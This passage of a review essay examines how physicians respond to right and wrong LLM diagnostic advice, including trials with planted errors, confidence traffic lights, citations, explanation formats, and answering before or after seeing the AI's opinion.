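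GPT-4o working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so on average they would have done better by copying its answers. But the physicians beat the AI in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, said these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the AI seemed to have missed. Some of the 31% may also reflect chance differences in scoring. Still, these cases are a reason to want physicians who can overrule the model, provided they can tell when to do so.

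LUMS presents the result as evidence that access to AI is not enough and that training is essential. The trial cannot show this, because the physicians in both groups had taken the course. The 27.5-point difference is the effect of giving GPT-4o to trained physicians, and nobody knows how much untrained physicians would have gained on the same cases.

The case for training therefore rests on a comparison with other trials. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, an earlier US trial, access to GPT-4 did not improve physicians' reasoning. According to Sánchez, physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also suggests that LLM support may help more when paired with AI-literacy training. That could be true, but the trials also differed in the model, the country and the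 physicians' starting level. Physicians who score 43% without AI have much more room to improve than those who score 74%.

The Lahore physicians evidently took much more from the model than the US physicians did. In Lahore, GPT-4o alone scored about 83%, some 40 points above the physicians without it, and access to it raised physicians' scores by 29 points. In the US trial, GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 18 points above the physicians without it, but access raised scores by only 2 points. The course may have taught the Lahore physicians to use the model well, or they may simply have deferred to it more. Skilful use and blind deference both produce high scores when the advice is mostly right, so researchers have to give physicians some wrong advice to tell them apart.

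### Planted errors in three of six cases

The same group did this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial published in *NEJM AI*. It ran from 20 June to 15 August 2025 with 44 physicians who had all completed the 20-hour course. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, in person or over a video call. They could use conventional diagnostic resources and choose whether to read GPT-4o's recommendations for each case. Half the physicians were offered GPT-4o's unmodified output. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three vignettes. The cases came in random order so that nobody could guess from the sequence which advice was wrong.

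The researchers altered GPT-4o's differential diagnoses to include errors. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, these were meant to be subtle but clinically significant, and detectable by trained doctors. Detectability matters because accepting an error counts as over-reliance only if the clinician could reasonably have spotted it. Whether the researchers achieved this could be checked directly by asking other doctors to look for mistakes in the altered text and counting how many they find. The registry entry also calls the errors "hallucinations", although people planned them, and a model's spontaneous errors may be easier or harder to notice.

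Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The scoring rules appear on Syfrah (2025), a website that copies trial registry entries. For each case, participants listed their three leading diagnoses and the findings for and against each. They earned 1 point for each plausible diagnosis and 1 for each correct response about the findings. They then named the diagnosis they thought most likely, which earned 18 points if it was the most accurate and 9 if it was merely reasonable. Finally, they could propose up to three next steps for evaluating the patient, worth up to 1 point each.

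If the graders gave one mark per diagnosis for supporting findings and one for opposing findings, a case was worth 30 points, 18 of which depended on the top diagnosis. The trial's earlier plan, registered in April 2025 as AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the top diagnosis at most 2 points out of 23, counted the same way. Under the later rules, the "diagnostic reasoning score" mostly measures whether the physician named the right disease. The trial's two outcomes therefore overlap heavily, and a drop in both is not much stronger evidence than a drop in one.

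| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The accuracy of the top diagnosis may include some half marks for reasonable answers. In both rows, the adjusted difference is larger than the simple one (11.6 and 14.4 points), but the loss is substantial either way. Reasoning scores also varied more with flawed advice (standard deviation 30.5 points) than with unmodified advice (19.7 points), as one would expect if physicians did well where the advice was right and badly where it was wrong.

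These averages understate the effect of wrong answers because they cover all six cases, and only three contained planted errors. If the errors did not affect the other three cases, the loss on the flawed ones was about twice the average, or roughly 28 points on the reasoning score and 37 points on the top diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was presumably larger still.

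Participants were free to ignore the tool, had other resources to check it against and had recently spent 20 hours learning about its strengths and limits, but this was not enough to protect them from its wrong advice. However, they had only about 12 minutes per case, and their mistakes could not harm a real patient. A doctor might check more carefully when treating a real patient, or less carefully at the end of a long shift.

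### The cost of errors and the net effect of AI

Both groups in the trial had AI advice, but only one group's advice contained planted errors. The 14-point difference therefore measures how much worse physicians do when errors are added to the advice. Testing whether they would have done better with no advice at all would require a group that works without AI.

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on this missing group. Suppose physicians score *R* when the advice is right, *W* when it is wrong and *U* when they work unaided. If a share *e* of the advice is wrong, the net effect of the tool is

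$$(1-e)(R-U)+e(W-U)$$

and the tool does more harm than good once *e* exceeds (*R* − *U*)/(*R* − *W*). The trial gives an *R* of about 85%. Subtracting the estimated loss of 28 points puts *W* at about 57%, if the six vignettes were equally hard. It gives no value for *U*, so the table tries three.

| Assumed score without AI | Effect of right advice | Effect of wrong advice | Share of wrong advice at which the tool becomes harmful |
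|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +35 points | +7 points | Never |
| 70% | +15 points | −13 points | 54% |
| 80% | +5 points | −23 points | 18% |

The top row could be right, because even a flawed recommendation can contain useful material, such as a sensible list of tests, that helps physicians who would have been lost without it. In the *Nature Health* trial, physicians who had taken the same course scored only 43% without an LLM. That score isn't directly comparable with those in the *NEJM AI* trial, because the *Nature Health* trial's pre-registered scoring gave far less weight to the top diagnosis and its vignettes may have been harder. Still, it makes it plausible that physicians in the *NEJM AI* trial were better off with a tool that was wrong half the time than with none.

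*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) measured the missing quantity, physicians' unaided accuracy, without recruiting a separate group. In the study, 228 physicians each decided how to support the circulation of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in four to six difficult vignettes. They saw AI advice on every case except one, which the researchers picked at random for each physician. On these unaided cases, physicians chose the best treatment only 47.1% of the time (106 of 225 decisions). When cases are this hard, many physicians who answer wrongly after reading wrong advice would have done so without it.

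Comparison with unaided answers can also strengthen the evidence of harm. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study in which incorrect prompts from detection software led readers to miss cancers that they had read correctly without it. The software clearly caused those errors. The Lahore researchers could have attributed errors to the ChatGPT advice in the same way if they had asked for a diagnosis before showing it. Their registered outcomes include no such first answer, so they cannot be used to calculate RAIR, RSR or the number of physicians who abandoned a correct diagnosis.

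The comparison group's "error-free" advice may still have contained a few errors. The researchers added none, but the advice was ordinary output from GPT-4o, which scored about 83% when working alone in the *Nature Health* trial. Any such errors would have lowered the comparison group's scores a little and made the gap between the groups understate the harm from wrong advice.

The error rate matters more, because half of the cases in the flawed group contained a clinically significant error, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a tool that failed so often on ordinary patients. The rate may be more realistic for hard cases. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians*, reports that OpenAI's o1, now an old model, reached the correct diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of early emergency cases. It was wrong in about a third, although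 the physicians in that study were wrong more often.

If a wrong answer always lowers the score by 28 points, the average loss is proportional to the error rate: 14 points at the trial's rate of 50%, about 3 points at 10% and under 1 point at 3%. But automation complacency could make each error reduce scores more when errors are rare. The trial's high error rate therefore exaggerates how often physicians would be misled in practice, but it may understate how likely each wrong answer is to mislead them.

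### Whether "automation bias" is the right name

The researchers attribute the lower scores to automation bias. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), had already defined the trial's purpose as measuring the extent and patterns of this bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from a colleague also harms a physician's reasoning. A doctor who phones a respected cardiologist and is given the wrong diagnosis may well accept it, but this would not be called automation bias.

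The objection is a good one, because automation bias means giving output more weight than it deserves *because it is automated*, and the trial did not vary the source of the advice. The physicians in the flawed group also received worse information than those in the comparison group. Even a perfectly rational doctor who knew that GPT-4o was usually right would sometimes follow its wrong advice. The planned comparison of average scores cannot separate such reasonable mistakes from excessive trust. Separating them would require knowing how strongly the other findings in each vignette contradicted the advice.

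An extra trial arm could show whether believing that the advice came from ChatGPT affects physicians' decisions. Physicians in this arm would get the same text, including the errors in three cases, but the researchers would tell them that an experienced colleague had written it. If they did as badly as the physicians who believed the text came from ChatGPT, the problem would be misinformation in general. If they did better on the flawed cases, the ChatGPT label would have made the other physicians less careful, and "automation bias" would be the right term. The three cases with correct advice would help show whether physicians trusted one source more overall.

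*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes a similar experiment by Gaube and colleagues. People wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice significantly reduced participants' accuracy whatever the label. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but not conclusively, because the experiment changed the label and not the writing style, so it could not detect any effect of LLMs' fluent, confident style.

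The name affects which training makes sense. If the weakness is specific to AI, a course on how LLMs fail is a sensible remedy. If physicians are equally vulnerable to any confident suggestion, it might be better to teach them to commit to their own diagnosis first and to look for findings that contradict a suggestion, whatever its source. The patients of the misled physicians would be no better off under either explanation. The same weakness could also do more damage with an LLM, because it is available for every case, whereas doctors consult colleagues about only some.

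### The missing untrained group

The *NEJM AI* trial shows that trained physicians remain susceptible to wrong advice. It does not show whether they are less susceptible than untrained physicians, because all 44 participants had taken the course. The course may have made them much less susceptible or had no effect. It may even have made them more susceptible, if 20 hours of practice with a capable model mainly taught them to trust it.

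To find out, researchers would have to randomise the training as well as the errors, which makes four groups. Let *R* be the average score with unmodified advice and *F* the average score when some of the advice is flawed. The benefit of training is then the loss that errors cause among untrained physicians minus the loss they cause among trained ones:

$$\text{benefit}=(R_{\text{untrained}}-F_{\text{untrained}})-(R_{\text{trained}}-F_{\text{trained}})$$

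The Lahore trial measured only the loss among trained physicians given wrong ChatGPT advice, which was 14 points. The course would have halved the loss if untrained physicians lost 28 points, but would have had no effect if they also lost 14.

All four groups are necessary because a course could reduce the loss from flawed advice by teaching physicians to distrust everything an LLM writes, which would also stop them from benefiting from its correct answers. If a trial tested only flawed advice, such a course would look successful. When the advice was unmodified, the under-reliance would show up as a lower score among the trained physicians.

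Such a trial would need more participants than the Lahore group recruited. If untrained physicians lost 21 points, training would have cut the loss by a third. Researchers would need about 240 physicians for an 80% chance of detecting this difference, judging by the width of the confidence interval in the *NEJM AI* trial. Giving half of them the full course would take 2,400 hours of physicians' time. Ideally, the other half would spend as long on a course about something else, so that extra teaching or motivation could not explain the result. This would double the total to 4,800 hours.

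No published trial appears to have randomised clinicians to AI-literacy training or no such training and then given both groups the same flawed advice. The closest is *Enhancing pediatric asthma management in underdeveloped regions through ChatGPT training for doctors*, which randomly assigned doctors to a five-minute lesson on either ChatGPT or searching the medical literature. The equal lesson lengths control for teaching time, but afterwards only the doctors taught about ChatGPT used it, while the others searched the internet. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from the tool rather than the lesson. The lesson was also much shorter than 20 hours.

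Work with students has not filled the gap. In the pilot study *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked with a chatbot in a purpose-built web application. The paper describes the evidence on automation bias at this stage of medical training as limited. The Lahore group has since studied warning signals displayed next to the advice, but *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) again enrolled only physicians who had already had AI training.

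Older research gives mixed guidance on what a proper trial would find. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) cites earlier work for the view that training does not reliably eliminate automation bias, but a warning about the bias helped in the flight-simulator study mentioned earlier. These findings are compatible, since training can reduce a bias without eliminating it. Neither shows whether 20 hours of training achieve more than a short warning, which matters to a hospital with thousands of staff to train.

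A hospital that already plans to train everyone could answer this at little extra cost. It could randomly choose who takes the course first, then give the same vignettes, some with flawed advice, to those who have finished and those still waiting.

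## Accuracy ratings and citations as signals of when to trust an answer

Training relies on clinicians to notice wrong answers themselves. Software can help by displaying a signal of how far to trust each answer, such as a confidence rating, a source or an explanation. This is useful if it leads clinicians to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, rather than just persuading them to accept more of both.

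### A traffic light next to ChatGPT's advice

After finding that planted errors misled trained physicians, the Lahore group tested whether a warning would protect them. In a trial posted in June 2026, Qazi and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors, and the physicians could choose whether to read the advice at all. According to the registry entry, a website displayed text prepared in advance instead of letting physicians chat with the model, so differences in prompting could not affect the results.

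One group saw only the recommendations. For the other group, the panel also showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, plus a numeric rating and a coloured light for the case at hand. The researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 to rate their confidence in the recommendation, and averaged the results to get the numeric rating. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was above the benchmark but below 100%, and green only if all three models reported 100% confidence. A standard safety warning stayed on the screen even when the light was green.

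Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the extra signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true benefit could therefore be barely noticeable, or about as large as the 14-point loss that planted errors caused in an earlier trial by the same researchers. If all of the benefit came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points on average.

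The trial cannot show which signal helped, because the same physicians got both the benchmark figure and the light. The benchmark figure may have helped little. Half of the advice in the trial was wrong, so ChatGPT's accuracy on standard datasets probably greatly overstated how reliable that advice was. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* also gives some reason to doubt that the figure helped. In that experiment, physicians considered a prediction model (not an LLM) more reliable after reading about its quality, yet most could not describe the validation procedures they had just read about. Separating the effects of the two signals would take four groups, given the benchmark figure alone, the light alone, both or neither.

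The average score also cannot distinguish better judgement from general distrust, which could raise scores when half of the advice is wrong but would not help in a hospital where errors are rare. A light that was red for every case could produce such distrust. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests of LLMs that look for mistakes in clinical notes. A model that flags every note can get a high overall score without telling good notes from bad. Qazi and colleagues planned to compare the nudge's effect across the three colours, which would help to rule out general distrust as the explanation. A third group shown random colours would be a stricter test, since any benefit in that group could only come from a general increase in caution.

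### Three models checking one answer

Qazi and colleagues averaged three models because a single model's confidence can be badly calibrated. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, an LLM predicted which patients would develop a complication after a brain haemorrhage. Its mean confidence was about 74 out of 100 when it was right and 73 when it was wrong. About a quarter of its high-confidence predictions were wrong.

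Sampling the same model repeatedly has a similar weakness. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, had a small model answer a set of medical exam questions eight times each. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and they were wrong on 100 of those. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

A model from another company was trained differently and may not have picked up the same misconception. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes having such a model read the first model's answer. If the second model assigns the answer a low probability, the software flags a likely error. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) tested almost the same three models as the Lahore trial on a task outside medicine, labelling 825 utterances that experts had already labelled. The more the models disagreed, the less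 accurate their majority answer was. Predictions also varied much more between companies than between models from one company.

Different companies' models still share many mistakes, perhaps because they learn from much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model marked the others' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. A traffic light based on LLM ratings could likewise show a wrong answer as reliable if the rating model makes the same mistake.

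*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 1,586 decisions based on US cancer guidelines. On 35.7% of the decisions, none of the models gave an answer that the strict scoring software accepted. This suggests that a panel of LLMs is a poor judge of many decisions, although the nine models would not necessarily have approved the same wrong recommendation, since a model can flag an answer as doubtful without being able to produce the right one.

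The errors in the Lahore trial were probably easier for the panel to catch than errors would be in practice. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, the model behind the original advice. Because people had planted the errors, GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it had not made, and could catch them much as an unrelated model would. It would be more likely to give a high rating to advice that contained its own mistake, and the other two models might make the same mistake. A trial that used ChatGPT's spontaneous errors would show how much of the benefit remains.

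Averaging can also hide disagreement between models. Suppose ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy is 85%, and two models give a wrong recommendation a rating of 95% while the third gives it 70%. The average is 86.7%, so the light is orange despite the third model's low rating. Using the lowest rating would turn the light red, but would also cause more false alarms.

### The cost of a wrong green light

A wrong answer with a green light may be more dangerous than the same answer with no light, because the physician has a reason not to check it. Some invented numbers show how this could cancel the benefit. Suppose physicians accept half of all wrong answers when there is no light. With the light, they accept 90% of the wrong answers marked green and 20% of those marked orange or red. If a share *g* of the wrong answers gets a green light, the share they accept is

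$$0.9g+0.2(1-g)=0.2+0.7g$$

When one wrong answer in ten gets a green light (*g* = 10%), physicians accept 27% of wrong answers, about half as many as without the light. The light stops helping when *g* reaches 43%, and above that it does harm. Its value therefore depends on how the panel rates ChatGPT's wrong answers. The panel's average accuracy over all answers could be excellent even if *g* were high.

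Qazi and colleagues required 100% confidence from all three models for a green light, which made a wrong green unlikely. However, such a strict rule presumably leaves many right answers orange, and physicians who see orange on most cases may stop paying attention to it. Clinics in Kenya have used traffic-light alerts with real patients, where a wrong green or an unnecessary orange has more serious consequences than in a vignette.

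### Citations and the answers physicians gave up

A citation gives the clinician a way to check an answer but does not rate it. Chanda and colleagues tested how physicians use citations with CORA, a retrieval-augmented tool that answers dermatology questions and displays the passages it relied on. The 46 participants, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in total. They first answered each question unaided. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage contained enough information to support it, and decided whether to keep or change their own. Nobody told them that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

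Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians were right both times in 498 decisions and wrong both times in 105. They corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones, and the difference between these two numbers is the whole of the net gain:

$$\frac{110-23}{736}=\frac{87}{736}\approx 11.8\ \text{percentage points}$$

RAIR was 64.3%: physicians adopted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 decisions where they were first wrong and CORA was right. RSR was 64.6%: they kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 decisions where they were first right and CORA was wrong, and gave it up in the other 17. Those 17 are part of the 23 correct answers that physicians gave up overall. The remaining six must come from questions that CORA also got right, so following wrong advice cannot explain them.

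RAIR and RSR were almost equal, so the large net gain came from CORA's accuracy. Helpful disagreements outnumbered harmful ones by 171 to 48. At the same RAIR and RSR, the gains and losses from following CORA would have cancelled out if harmful disagreements had been 1.8 times as common as helpful ones. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so physicians would have done better on average by copying its answer every time.

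The results look very different when split by whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| | No citation judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's answer when it was right and they were wrong (RAIR) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and CORA was wrong (RSR) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
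| Corrected minus lost answers | 17 − 2 = 15 | 93 − 15 = 78 |

When physicians saw no support, they rejected nearly all the wrong answers but also two thirds of the right ones. When they saw support, they switched to CORA's answer 77% of the time if it was right and 65% of the time if it was wrong. Perceived support therefore made them much more willing to switch, but when they saw it, they were not much more likely to switch to a right answer than to a wrong one.

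Perceived support was a partial guide to accuracy. On the 192 questions that three physicians each rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support and 65.8% of the time when they did not. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 decisions in the right-hand column, so a physician with no other information would have been sensible to switch. But the 23 exceptions looked just as well supported. Chanda and colleagues explain that a passage can concern the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that would make the answer correct.

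The study does not establish that citations caused physicians to abandon right answers, because the researchers did not randomise whether the cited passages supported CORA's answers. Physicians judged support themselves after seeing each answer, and those who already found it convincing may have read the passage more generously. All of them saw citations, so the study cannot show whether they would have resisted the same wrong answers better without any. Some of the improvement may also have come from thinking again. The RSR figures rest on only 48 decisions, and the 34.8% on 23, with a confidence interval of 17.2% to 52.6%. The gap between 92.0% and 34.8% is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. Chanda and colleagues suggest an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with supporting passages, passages that only match the topic, contradictory passages or no citation.

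Citations could be either more or less persuasive in everyday use than in the study. The study required clinicians to judge every passage, a step they might skip when busy. It also hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks, and showing them might have increased trust. It used only the questions for which CORA's software rated the evidence it found as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set.

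### Explanations of a diagnosis

An explanation gives the clinician an argument to check instead of a source. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, typing a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list, for a total of 2,020 assessments. The control group had no LLM. The other groups each saw one kind of GPT-4 output, with any mistakes left in: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five likeliest diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning (a "chain of thought").

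The ranges in the table's last two columns reflect whether GPT-4's explanation was itself right or wrong. For the list of five, "followed" means giving the first diagnosis on the list.

| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no LLM (95% confidence interval) | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
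| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, 7.2 points above the bare diagnosis and 9.7 above the list. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to radiologists spotting mistakes more easily when they could follow the reasoning. The last column only partly supports that explanation. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses less often with step-by-step reasoning than with the list, but about as often as with the bare diagnosis. The reasoning more clearly increased the share of GPT-4's correct diagnoses that they followed.

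GPT-4 also gave better advice when it reasoned step by step. It got 16 of 20 diagnoses right, compared with 15 in one of the other formats and 13 in the other, counting only the first diagnosis on its list. Part of the radiologists' improvement must come from this. Step-by-step reasoning still did better in an analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, but it had no significant advantage among cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong. That comparison leaves out the cases where the format could have mattered most, and 20 cases are too few to settle the question. The 30% in the last column is based on only four wrong diagnoses. The radiologists also didn't record a diagnosis before seeing GPT-4's, so some who "followed" a wrong one might have reached it anyway.

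The result for the list is surprising because doctors write differential diagnoses to avoid settling on one idea too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete and discourages the reader from thinking of a sixth. This may be part of the explanation, but in three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list. Clinicians who ask a chatbot for a differential diagnosis should therefore question the order of the list.

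Clinicians have another reason not to treat a convincing explanation as proof. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), pairs of models gave the same answer to clinical questions 81% of the time, but the medical concepts they cited as reasons overlapped by only 9% on average. If models can justify the same answer in such different ways, some of the justifications probably played little part in producing it. In the radiology experiment, whenever GPT-4's step-by-step output reached a wrong diagnosis, the explanation was wrong too. A radiologist could spot the mistake by checking the reasoning against the image, but not by checking whether the reasoning fitted the diagnosis.

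### Signals that help and signals that persuade

Many studies of these signals measure whether users trust the tool, which is weak evidence of whether they trust it at the right times. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that displays the guideline passages behind its answers. They rated 84% of UroBot's sources as verifiable, against 35% of ChatGPT's, and trusted UroBot more. UroBot's recommendations were also right more often (73% compared with 50%), so the extra trust was partly deserved. But this overall preference does not show whether the urologists trusted UroBot less in the 27% of cases where it was wrong. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations increased non-experts' trust in LLM answers even when the researchers had picked the citations at random.

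Changing an answer's tone does not seem to help much either. *But it sounded confident* tested how members of the public, not clinicians, responded to right and wrong medical advice from a chatbot, worded either confidently or tentatively. They generally rated the chatbot as confident with either wording. Disclaimers made them only slightly more willing to seek a second opinion, and the effect depended heavily on the scenario. Clinicians might be more sensitive to a hesitant answer, but if every answer carries the same warning, they cannot use it to decide which answers to doubt.

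The traffic light has the best evidence of helping physicians when advice may be wrong, because physicians made better decisions with it in a randomised trial. It also changes from case to case, and two of its three ratings come from models that did not write the advice. Its main weakness is that all the models can make the same error. Looking for evidence against an answer before displaying it might help. When Wang and colleagues gave models documents that challenged their unanimous answers, the models changed 14% to 26.5% of the wrong answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning, but the models kept most of their wrong answers.

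Citations help only if the clinician checks whether the cited passage establishes the answer for this patient. CORA's users often misjudged this even when the study made them check. Chanda and colleagues propose that software should show when its search found only weak evidence, and whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject. In the radiology experiment, step-by-step explanations worked better than a ranked list, though mainly because radiologists followed more of the correct advice.

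Confidence intervals and probabilities may work better than any of these signals. The University of California, San Francisco has registered a trial in which clinicians see AI predictions for patients with chest pain or breathlessness, with and without a 95% confidence interval. The trial measures both diagnostic accuracy and trust.

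## AI as first opinion or second opinion in diagnosis

Besides adding confidence ratings and citations to an AI's answer, a hospital could control when clinicians see it, either by showing it from the start or by requiring them to record their own diagnosis first. Interest in this choice grew after an early trial in which GPT-4 did very well alone but hardly helped the physicians who used it.

### Two trials of unmodified GPT-4

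For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 US physicians spent an hour in late 2023 working through up to six vignettes. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. They scored only 2 points higher than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but GPT-4 alone far outscored both groups.

All the physicians in the GPT-4 group whose chat logs survived did use the chatbot, but they had no training in writing prompts, whereas the researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds before testing GPT-4 alone. The researchers also suggested that physicians might have anchored on their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. Sánchez points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

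In a second trial, physicians did better with GPT-4 than without it. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) tested management decisions, such as whether a patient with a lung nodule should have a biopsy now or more scans later. These decisions often have no single right answer. The 92 physicians received information about five cases in stages, as they might in a hospital. They scored 43.0% with GPT-4 and 35.7% without it, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%.

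Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. The extra time explains little of the gain, which was still 5.4 points after adjusting for it. Their longer answers explain more of it, since adjusting for length reduced the gain to 3.7 points. The scoring credited correct statements without penalising wrong ones, which favours longer answers. In a separate rating, 7.7% of answers written with GPT-4 could have caused severe harm, compared with 7.5% of those written without it.

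### A chatbot that compares two opinions

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, changed how physicians worked with GPT-4 without retraining the model. They instructed it to compare its own analysis of a case with the physician's, show where the two agreed and disagreed, and give the evidence for and against each diagnosis. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. The researchers randomly assigned 27 to see the AI's opinion first and 43 to see it second.

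| Step | AI first | AI second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The physician pastes the vignette into the system | The physician answers the case using conventional resources |
| 2 | The AI lists five diagnoses and seven next steps | The physician pastes in the vignette and their own answers |
| 3 | The physician analyses the case and can ask for a comparison of the two opinions | The AI lists five diagnoses and seven next steps, then compares the two opinions |
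| 4 | The physician can discuss the case with the AI before submitting answers | The physician can discuss the case with the AI, then keeps or revises the original answers |

Average scores were 85% with AI first, 82% with AI second and 75% with conventional resources only. The paper reports three figures for the AI alone: 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. The 87% is probably a mean and the 90% a rounded median. All three are based on 30 of the AI's responses. Neither group of physicians scored significantly differently from the AI.

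The 75% is the average of the first answers from the physicians who saw the AI second, not the score of a separate control group. Their rise to 82% therefore includes any benefit of looking at the case again. They also knew they could revise their answers, so they may have put less effort into the first attempt than someone with only one chance. The 10-point advantage of seeing the AI first does not depend on a second look, but it is measured against the same provisional answers.

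Everett and colleagues used the same vignettes and scoring as the 2024 trial, and physicians without AI scored almost the same in both. They conclude that the custom design produced the larger gain. This is plausible, but 39% of their physicians already used generative AI every week, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. A facilitator also showed Everett's physicians how to paste in the whole vignette, while those in the earlier trial could use GPT-4 however they liked. To test whether comparing opinions matters, a trial would need a group that pastes the whole vignette into ordinary ChatGPT.

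### The argument for answering first

Requiring clinicians to record a diagnosis before they see the AI's is a form of cognitive forcing, a way of interrupting quick, intuitive judgement so that people reason through the problem. Checklists and a compulsory pause before diagnosis are other examples. Clinicians who have committed to a diagnosis can compare it with the AI's, and any disagreement gives them a reason to check. If they read a plausible wrong answer first, they may never think of the right one. The recorded diagnoses would also let a hospital calculate RAIR and RSR for its own staff.

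In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study, German trainees in general practice typically described forming their own view and then using an LLM to check it. One said they let themselves be inspired but not persuaded. But people may not notice when they have been persuaded, so experiments are better evidence than these accounts.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing on 199 members of the public. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that identified it correctly 75% of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others were given a form of cognitive forcing: they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the suggestion. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it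 64% of the time with immediate suggestions and 48% of the time with cognitive forcing.

This was an improvement, but people without AI did much better on the same questions, identifying the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% under cognitive forcing and 8% with immediate suggestions. Across all questions, forcing did not significantly improve accuracy. The three forcing designs had similar results, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people answer first over simply delaying the AI's suggestion. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, which suggests that effective designs could be unpopular in hospitals.

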